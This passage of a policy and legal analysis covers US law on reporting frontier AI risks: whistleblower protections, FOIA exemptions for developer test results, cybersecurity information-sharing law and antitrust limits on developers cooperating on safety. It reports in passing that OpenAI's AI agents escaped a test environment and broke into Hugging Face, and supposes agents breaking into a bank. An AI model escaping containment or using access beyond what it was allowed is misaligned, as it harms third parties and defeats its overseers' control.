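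In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defense authorization act with nearly identical protections, extended to cover contractors. That could matter to outside evaluators, many of whom are not employees of the developers they test. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

The amendment has had trouble reaching a vote. The House passed its defense bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, but the Senate's 50 to 46 vote was not enough to bring its own version to the floor, according to POGO (2026), a group that investigates government waste and misconduct. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text. POGO expected that the Senate might use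 that text to go straight into negotiations with the House. The negotiators could still add the protections, but senators would not have debated them on the floor.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a safety warning. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had shared.

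The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

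Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. An outsider who doesn't know what the researchers shared can't say which account is closer to the truth.

Section 1833(b) would probably not have helped them, because METR is not a government body and the immunity does not prevent dismissal. Grassley's bill would offer more protection, but a law that protects reports to managers and officials could leave it unclear whether an evaluator hired by the company counts as either. Congress could settle this by listing such evaluators among the people employees can safely report to.

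Later that month, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked the company to keep training of its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. The letter can't compel OpenAI to do either.

#### Outside evaluators

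Evaluators are likely to learn more in the coming months. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that OpenAI said it would match this. On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits their companies to independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

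An evaluator inside a company can see failures that a government tester with access only to the finished model would miss. But the evaluator usually depends on the developer for access and often has to accept its confidentiality terms. If those terms forbid contact with the government, the evaluator could discover a serious danger and have no safe way to report it.

CAISI could deal with this in its own agreements by asking each developer to let its evaluators report serious dangers to a named official without asking permission. The developer would receive a copy at the same time so it could correct mistakes and mark its trade secrets. If a developer refuses, BIS can send the evaluator a section 705 order while the DPA remains in force, because the power covers any person who has the information. A private confidentiality contract is generally no defense to a valid order.

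## Protecting collected information from public records requests

Once BIS has a developer's test results, a journalist or a rival company can ask for a copy under FOIA without giving a reason. If BIS refuses and the requester sues, the bureau has to show a judge that one of FOIA's exemptions covers each record it withheld. To limit this risk, Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges careful controls on anything companies voluntarily share under Executive Order 14409.

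Fears that public records requests will expose genuine trade secrets are mostly exaggerated. Several exemptions can protect them, and there is no known case of FOIA exposing a frontier developer's secrets. Requesters are interested in the subject, however. One sought developers' disclosures to the government in 2024, but the outcome does not appear to be public. On January 10, 2024, 16 days before BIS sent its mandatory survey, the conservative foundation AFPF sued the Commerce Department for records, including those mentioning both AI and the Defense Production Act (AFPF 2024).

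Developers have more reason to worry about records that would embarrass them without helping a competitor, and about what officials write after testing a model themselves. An agency can also release information by mistake.

FOIA requests can take so long that a test score may no longer be useful to a rival by the time an agency releases it. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, and their backlog reached an all-time high, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

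### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is confidential and that the government obtained from a person or company. Apart from model weights and training methods, most of what officials collect has to qualify as confidential, and courts have changed the test for that twice:

| Case | Records | When information is confidential |
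|---|---|---|
| *National Parks v. Morton* (1974) | Finances of businesses operating in national parks | Release would probably make such information harder for the government to get, or cause the company substantial competitive harm |
| *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992) | Safety reports that a nuclear industry group gave regulators voluntarily | If volunteered, when the owner would not customarily publish it; if compelled, the 1974 test still applied |
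| *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) | Individual stores' food stamp sales | The owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least if the government promised privacy |

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2019 test now applies, and it favors developers. A company no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. But it must keep the information private in practice, so a score in a published system card gets no protection. The Court left open whether the government must also promise to keep the information private. BIS can avoid that question by making the promise in writing.

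*Argus Leader* also shows why a company may not want to rely on an agency to defend its secrets. The newspaper asked for the sales figures in 2011. The Agriculture Department lost in the trial court and chose not to appeal, so a grocery trade association had to take over the case, which it won eight years after the request.

Incident reports might not count as "commercial" information. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about suppliers of execution drugs, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information is not commercial just because its release would have commercial consequences. A developer therefore can't protect an incident report merely by showing that its release would drive away customers. But the same court had earlier accepted that safety reports from nuclear plants were commercial, so an account of how a company's product failed has a reasonable chance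 of qualifying.

Exemption 4 also requires that the government obtained the information from someone else. If CAISI tests a model and writes up the results, the government has produced that information itself. The exemption would still cover any passages that reveal what the developer supplied, such as details of the model's design. CAISI could argue that a score also reveals something about a model the company lent it in confidence, but the score's protection would be less certain than if the company had submitted it. The government's own test results, which are the most reliable evidence about a model, may therefore have weaker protection than the developer's account of it.

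### Secrecy statutes, classified records and internal advice

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over disclosure or specify the kinds of information to withhold. If Congress passed it after October 28, 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 by number, a requirement that is easy to overlook when drafting an AI reporting law.

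Section 705(d) of the DPA probably qualifies as a withholding statute under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. It specifies what officials must keep secret, and it is old enough that it does not have to cite the exemption. The D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987) that the Trade Secrets Act does not qualify because it is too general. A developer that volunteers its test results to CAISI, instead of giving them to BIS under section 705, therefore usually has to rely on Exemption 4.

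Exemption 1 protects information that meets an executive order's criteria for classification and that the government has properly classified under that order. Husch Blackwell (2024), a law firm seeking records from BIS in an unrelated dispute, complained that the bureau had used this and other exemptions to withhold documents wholesale without justifying it. Judges tend to defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security, however. Exemption 1 may be the strongest protection for a biological test result, but classification makes the result harder to share with people who could act on it.

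Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and recommendations made before a decision. It would protect a BIS analyst's memo recommending restrictions on a model, but generally not the developer's report attached to that memo, because the developer is an outsider with its own interests. The exemption also does not let an agency keep its final rules secret. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from an agency's "working law", which the public is entitled to see.

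### Foreseeable harm and the company's right to object

Under a test Congress added in 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The agency must also release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

Courts are still working out what this means for business information. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about clinical trial data, the federal appeals court in New York required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests to withhold information. This restores part of the inquiry into harm that *Argus Leader* had removed. Agencies can argue that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits release, which would make proof of harm unnecessary. Because that argument may fail, an official should ask the developer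 to explain the harm in detail, for example that a competitor could infer the size of its next model from a particular figure, rather than just say that the information is sensitive.

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information that might be commercially confidential. The company can object, and if the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why and give the company time to go to court. Lawyers call the resulting case a reverse FOIA suit.

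In *Chrysler v. Brown*, the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. A company suing to block release therefore needs another law that forbids it. The Trade Secrets Act is usually enough, since it covers at least as much as Exemption 4. The judge normally considers only the evidence the agency had when it decided, so a developer that sends the agency a one-line objection and saves its real arguments for court may lose.

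### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

CISA 2015 offers companies a more complete set of protections, but only for cybersecurity information. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as software flaws, methods of exploiting them and signs of an attack, and "defensive measures", such as a way to detect or block one. It applies to developers' information unevenly:

| Information | Covered? |
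|---|---|
| The software flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape their test | Yes |
| How the agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| A score showing that an unreleased model can find such flaws | Doubtful, since it describes an ability and no particular flaw or attack |
| A rival's attempt to copy a model by collecting its answers | Doubtful, since the law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service |
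| Results of a biological weapons test | No |
| Plans for the next training run | No |

Congress wrote the definitions with hackers attacking computer systems in mind, so they don't cover a model that deceives its developer or explains how to grow a pathogen unless it also threatens a computer system. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, said the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add others, including one for distillation attacks, which copy a model by training another on its answers (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

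For information that does fit, the law provides four main protections:

- Public records. Agencies must withhold the information under Exemption 3, and state public records laws don't apply to it either.
- Liability. Nobody can sue a company for sharing the information in the way the law prescribes.
- Antitrust. Companies can exchange the information with one another for cybersecurity purposes, but they can't use this as cover for fixing prices.
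- Regulation. Officials generally can't use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them, although the information may inform new cybersecurity rules.

When a company shares information with the federal government, the law generally protects the company from lawsuits only if it uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that reports a software flaw by emailing a contact at CAISI may keep the FOIA protection but lose the protection from lawsuits. The company must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

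#### The dispute over renewal

CISA 2015 was due to last ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. Congress has since extended it only for short periods. The latest extension, in September 2026, moved its expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), when the DPA is also due to expire.

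Information that companies share before the Act lapses stays protected afterwards. Suppose a developer learns that its agents have broken into a bank and reports the method through the Homeland Security channel on December 10. That report keeps its protection. If the developer instead waits until December 12 and Congress has not renewed the law, it has no liability protection under the Act, and an agency that receives a FOIA request would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold the report.

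Most of Congress seems to support renewal. The House's version of the annual defense bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate's does not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long extension to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, which is a different kind of contact between government and companies from the kind the law covers. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency called CISA, whose past work on disinformation angered Paul. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a simple extension.

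On November 1, 35 business groups urged Congress to put the ten-year extension in the final defense bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that attackers can now use AI to exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered, so defenders need to share information quickly and with legal certainty. Democrats' midterm victory may end the stalemate, since Paul would lose the committee chair in January. Maggie Hassan, the committee's second most senior Democrat, co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the law unchanged for ten years. Another Peters bill, written during the law's 2025 lapse, would have retroactively protected companies for what they shared during the lapse.

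The effects of this uncertainty are hard to measure. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how companies share information, though he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged new organizations from starting. The government has had more at stake since July 2026, when it launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse to coordinate the use of AI in finding and fixing software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes participation as voluntary and warns that the protections for sharing may be temporary. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from its suit over the government's AI rules, quotes a senior official as saying that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

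### Critical infrastructure information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 could fill part of the gap. It protects nonpublic information about the security of systems such as power grids, water plants and communications networks, but only if a company voluntarily sends the information to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement asking for protection. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, then decides whether the information qualifies.

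| | CISA 2015 | Critical infrastructure law | DPA section 705 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyber threats and defenses | Threats to critical infrastructure, physical or digital | Information needed to administer the DPA |
| How officials get it | Voluntarily | Voluntarily | By demand |
| Protection from FOIA | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Protection from state records laws | Yes | Yes | Not express |
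| Protection from lawsuits | Covers the act of sharing | Limits use of the information as evidence | Covers compliance with an order |
| Antitrust protection for exchanges | Yes | No | No |
| Expires | December 11, 2026 | No expiry date | December 11, 2026 |

The 2002 law suits a test result showing that a model can disable a water plant, because the result concerns a threat to infrastructure, even if it reveals no new software flaw. The law suits biological test results less well. It doesn't cover reports that an agency has legally compelled, and it doesn't stop officials from using protected facts that they also learn independently. A single mention of the power grid doesn't protect an entire safety report. But the law will remain in force even if Congress lets the other two lapse on December 11, so officials should have the paperwork for using it ready.

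### What an official should do

Most of the work of protecting a record comes before anyone asks for it. Suppose BIS wants a developer's hacking and biological test results and expects a FOIA request for them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the statute first. A demand under section 705 gives both sets of results the best protection while the DPA is in force. If the company prefers to volunteer them, it can send any software flaws through the Homeland Security channel and ask for critical infrastructure protection for results about power or water systems. The biological results will need Exemption 4 or classification.

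2. Record the assurance. The request should promise to keep the information confidential to the extent the law allows and should cite the relevant statute. If BIS is using section 705, it should also state that it deems the answers confidential.

3. Get the company to mark its secrets when it submits them. Marks on individual paragraphs are more credible than "confidential" on every page. The company should briefly explain how it keeps each type of information private and what harm release would cause.

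4. Keep separate files. The developer can put its test methods in an annex and the general findings in a summary that BIS could release. BIS's own advice should go in another document, so that nobody has to untangle the company's facts from the government's opinions later.

5. Take fewer copies. FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls, so a log that an official reads on the company's computer and leaves there is probably not covered, though the official's notes are.

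6. When a request arrives, tell the company immediately. FOIA normally gives an agency 20 business days to decide. BIS could notify the developer by day 3 and ask for objections by day 10, which would leave it two weeks to review the records.

7. Release the rest. BIS might withhold the prompts that testers used but release the date of the test and the general kind of danger it measured. A judge is more likely to trust an agency that has visibly tried to separate the two.

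These steps would not protect an official who overstates the case for secrecy. If BIS classifies a score that the developer has already published, the requester can point this out, and the judge may then doubt BIS's other claims.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The most important FOIA dispute over frontier AI so far concerns the government's own rules. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409, the names of the companies involved and the government's legal authority for it. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy requested expedited processing, which FOIA allows when a group that mainly informs the public shows an urgent need.

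The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. It had proposed its first FOIA regulations only that March (Office of the National Cyber Director's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026)). Another White House office asked Protect Democracy to resend the request by a different method. BIS and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days allowed for a decision on expedited processing. Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1.

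The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30, 84 days after the original request, ONCD refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms. ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog's account of the letter and index, gives the contents:

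| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD said it could not separate out any releasable passage in these 30 records. The index lists no document setting out the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none has been reported since.

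#### How strong the government's claims are

The government's case for withholding is weakest for the framework. In August an unnamed White House official reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Executive Order 14409 calls for classified benchmarks but not a classified framework. ONCD now says that release could cause "grave damage to national security". The government can classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official oversees an individual review, so the August remark does not rule out classification. But a judge may ask why the White House had already gone over the framework with selected companies if its release could do such damage.

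Exemption 5 is also a poor fit for the framework. The document looks like a final policy that agencies are applying, so it is hard to describe as advice given before a decision. ONCD also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. The framework has probably been shared with fewer people, but they include company employees.

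ONCD relied on CISA 2015 to claim Exemption 3. That law protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government, but the framework is a policy that officials wrote and showed to companies. The government might argue that the framework describes a defensive procedure or contains information from developers, but neither argument would obviously justify withholding all seven pages. If the court accepts this use of CISA 2015, developers will gain broader protection than the text of the law suggests, at least until the law expires.

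ONCD has a better case for withholding the emails. It says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful model would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model. Requesters could still ask for the dates of the emails or the number of partners.

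The government can probably withhold the draft executive order under Exemption 5, since it is a draft that includes discussion with government lawyers. But ONCD cites it as the record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If no other document identifies that authority, the government may win the exemption claim without the public learning the legal basis for either.

### Whether the rules should be secret too

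Governments have good reasons to keep some details of model reviews confidential. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and companies might stop sharing customer lists if officials published them. Some of the framework's critics concede that the government might legitimately withhold portions of it, but argue that the government must publish the standards, requirements and structure. They took this position in a letter to President Trump that ARI (2026), an AI policy group, organized with 27 other organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress.

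Statements filed with Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) describe how secrecy harms people outside the process. Josh Becker, a California state senator working on AI standards, said that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, said investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknown one. Arthur Rothrock's legal software company lost access to two Anthropic models without notice in June, when BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control order. He said he still can't tell whether the models he builds on might disappear again, or whether his competitors have early access to new ones.

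These witnesses have an interest in the outcome, and Bohm's firm would profit from clear federal standards. Their complaint is still convincing because they are asking for the rules, not for any developer's test results. Protect Democracy also suspects favoritism, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Nobody outside the process can check whether retaliation has affected the choice of trusted partners, which is a problem for both honest officials and the public.

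Secrecy also appears to extend to the government's own findings. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its model tests. By contrast, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach on August 26, about six weeks after the event. The same day, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. OpenAI evidently thought it could explain a serious failure in detail without revealing its most valuable secrets.

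Publishing the framework could help officials learn more from developers, because companies could better predict what would happen if they volunteered an alarming result. The largest developers may already have learned the terms at their White House meetings. A smaller company that was not invited has to guess, and its lawyers will probably tell it to assume the worst consequences.

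## Bringing several developers together under antitrust law

After one developer's software agents escape from a test, officials will want to know whether the other developers have the same weakness. Bringing engineers from every company together seems like the quickest way to find out, but the companies are competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another and agree to do.

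A company that reports to an agency by itself faces little antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on dealings between competitors, applies only to agreements, and a developer that answers an order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under section 705 of the Defense Production Act has made no agreement with a rival. BIS could collect a report from each developer, compare them and send all the developers a general warning. But sending the same questions to the whole industry may require months of clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes a joint meeting more attractive to the agency.

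A meeting between competitors can violate antitrust law even if a government official attends. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would have given them no immunity, because Congress had set a formal procedure for obtaining immunity. The Justice Department can prosecute violations, and the FTC, state attorneys general and customers can also sue. Customers who win damages receive three times their losses.

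### How courts judge an exchange of information

A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, mainly those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. This means that a company can't defend itself by showing that it had good reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Sharing information usually falls under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the legality of an exchange depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. A federal appeals court in New York was more specific in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared their employees' pay. An exchange is more suspicious if:

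- a few companies dominate the market;
- the information concerns current or future plans;
- it identifies individual companies;
- customers can't see it;
- the companies meet to discuss it.

A private meeting of the five leading American developers would have at least two of these features, whatever was discussed. A plaintiff may later present even a legal exchange of information as evidence of a secret agreement on prices or release dates.

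### Four topics at one meeting

Suppose CAISI invites the five companies to a private meeting and puts four topics on the agenda:

| Topic | Antitrust risk | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that agents exploited | Low | Discuss only the flaw and the fix |
| A test result showing a dangerous capability | Arguable | Share the type of danger and the test method, and give scores only to officials |
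| A planned release date | High | Each company tells officials separately |
| An agreement to delay training | Very high | Ask Congress for a law, or use DPA section 708 |

The engineers can safely discuss the software flaw. CISA 2015 exempts such exchanges from antitrust law until December 11, and they would probably be lawful under the rule of reason even without the exemption, since a flaw reveals little about a company's prices or plans. The engineers should not go on to say that the fix will delay their next model by a month.

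The test result is harder to judge under antitrust law. Sharing it can help other developers find the same danger in their own models, and a court could count safer models as a benefit to customers. But a score from an unreleased model also shows rivals how far ahead a company is. This is much less of a problem once the model is on sale. Before then, a developer could tell its rivals that models may now be able to help with a particular step in making a pathogen, and describe how to test for that ability, without saying which model helped or how well.

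Rivals rarely need each other's release dates for safety reasons. If one company learns that another will not release its next model until March, it can take its time with its own and keep charging the same prices. CAISI may need the dates to schedule tests under Executive Order 14409, but it can ask each company privately and keep the answers confidential.

An agreement to delay training is the riskiest topic because a court could treat it as a limit on output, and therefore as illegal per se. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the companies might not do much better under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic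 policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

The government has used antitrust law against cooperation on a public danger before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on smog to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers would object that slowing AI down would make it safer, whereas delaying pollution controls made cars dirtier, but their lawyers will still see the similarity.

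The risk also depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed safety test at one developer leads the others to pause similar work:

| Version | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
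| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk of being illegal per se |
| Each company separately hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint limit on output |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

A pause is more credible if the companies make firm commitments, check on one another and penalize cheating, but all of these are evidence of an agreement.

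### What federal guidance remains

Companies have less official guidance on these questions than they did in 2022. In 2023 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew a set of policy statements on health care that companies in other industries had also used when sharing information. The statements had said that the agencies would normally not challenge a survey if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies, and the figures were combined so that nobody could identify a contributor.

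In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors. They offered no replacement and encouraged businesses to read the statutes and case law, according to Mondaq. The law firm Keller and Heckman says the agencies now judge each collaboration case by case.

The old guidelines would have given frontier developers little certainty anyway. Their "safety zones" covered collaborations with at most 20 percent of a market, or research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. A project that included all the leading developers would probably have met neither condition.

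New guidelines may be coming. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what the guidelines should cover, and listed information sharing as a possible topic. The agencies were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November. Companies sharing information about software flaws can also cite a 2014 joint statement, which neither withdrawal covered, that says properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

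### Protections that companies can use

#### A neutral intermediary

Companies can report to an outsider that removes names, dates and scores before passing on a warning. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that developers need such an intermediary because sharing information directly risks breaking antitrust law. That claim is probably too strong for software flaws but sensible for test results. An intermediary gives no immunity, and it can do little to hide a company's identity when only five companies could be the source. CAISI could play this role, as long as its warnings comply with the Trade Secrets Act.

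#### A business review letter

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department may say that it has no present intention to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't answer. In 2014 it told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a proposed platform for sharing information about cyberattacks.

A favorable letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. It covers only future conduct, so companies have to ask before they start. The reply can take months, but the agencies can commit to a faster one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised in a joint statement on collaboration to answer questions about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The law firm Pillsbury cites the statement as an example of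 targeted guidance. The agencies could make the same promise for AI safety without a new law.

#### A voluntary agreement under section 708

Section 708 of the DPA offers the strongest protection. It works roughly as follows:

1. The President, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense and invites companies to draft an agreement.
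2. Officials and companies meet to write it. The Justice Department and the FTC can attend, and the meetings are public unless there are legal grounds to close them.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, under government supervision.

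Companies that follow the agreement then have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. LawAI suggests that companies could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, and even to set a pace for increasing the size of training runs. Unlike section 705, section 708 has no expiry date.

In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency took about three months to go from its first public meeting to an agreement on pandemic medical supplies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The Trump administration used the same section in 2025 to bring nuclear fuel companies together. The main obstacle to using it for AI is political, because the administration itself would have to invite developers to cooperate.

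#### Petitioning immunity

Competitors may jointly ask the government to act, even if the law they want would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned against truckers. Developers can therefore sign a joint letter asking Congress to limit training runs.

Developers can't jointly limit training runs to persuade Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even though its aim was to get a new law.

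### The Frontier Model Forum and GOLD EAGLE

Some developers already share safety information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In late 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member.

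The members share information under a contract, which gives them no special protection from antitrust law. They have to rely on the rule of reason and, for cyber threats, on CISA 2015. Felstead notes that very few details about how the sharing works are public. The contract also gives the government no right to see what the members tell one another, so the companies could all know about a danger that officials have not heard of.

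GOLD EAGLE, by contrast, is a government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has found. K&L Gates says that the White House announced it on July 14, 2026, and that the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it. Participants report flaws, and the clearinghouse checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws to fix first. It doesn't handle active breaches, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have used it to report the flaw that let the agents escape, but not the break-in itself.

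GOLD EAGLE's claimed legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The President can order agencies to run a clearinghouse, but can't exempt companies from the Sherman Act by order. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that neither the order nor the White House announcement cites CISA 2015 as GOLD EAGLE's basis. Companies can still claim that law's protections if what they share fits its definitions. Wiley Rein suggests that the terms of participation could fill gaps if the law lapses. Such terms could help keep reports confidential, but they couldn't stop a customer from bringing an antitrust suit. The risk of such a suit is small as long as companies report flaws to the government and don't discuss their business plans with one another.

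### Meetings that must be open to the public

Officials who bring developers together must also consider the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. It applies when an agency seeking collective advice sets up or manages a group that includes outsiders. The agency must file a charter, balance the membership, normally announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and let the public attend. It can close a session to discuss trade secrets or classified information, but only through a formal process.

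Whether FACA applies depends largely on what officials ask for. It probably applies if CAISI asks five companies to recommend a security standard together, but probably not if CAISI asks each of them how its test environments work, because the government's regulations exclude meetings held to exchange facts or to hear individual opinions. Labeling a standing committee "individual" would not avoid FACA if its members actually negotiate joint recommendations.

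A prepared list of questions for a private meeting could also need clearance from OMB under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA). OMB exempts questions that officials ask at public meetings, but no developer would reveal its secrets there.

The Homeland Security Act lets the Department of Homeland Security exempt its advisory committees from FACA. The department used this power in 2006 to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where officials could talk privately with companies that run critical infrastructure. It ended the council in March 2025, and by early 2026 it was planning a successor called ANCHOR, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience. Before inviting developers to meet through ANCHOR, an official should confirm that it is operating and has the old council's exemption. That exemption covered only FACA, so companies would still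 need to follow antitrust law.

There are two other ways to meet in private. Activities under an approved section 708 agreement are exempt from FACA. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, can also exempt a committee his office sets up if national security requires it. He may be able to use this power for some of the Super Intelligence Force's consultations.

### Whether the fear is exaggerated

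Companies probably exaggerate the antitrust risk of sharing safety information. Felstead, who wants more legal protection for them, concedes that most such cooperation would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and no federal agency is known to have challenged developers for sharing safety findings. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests.

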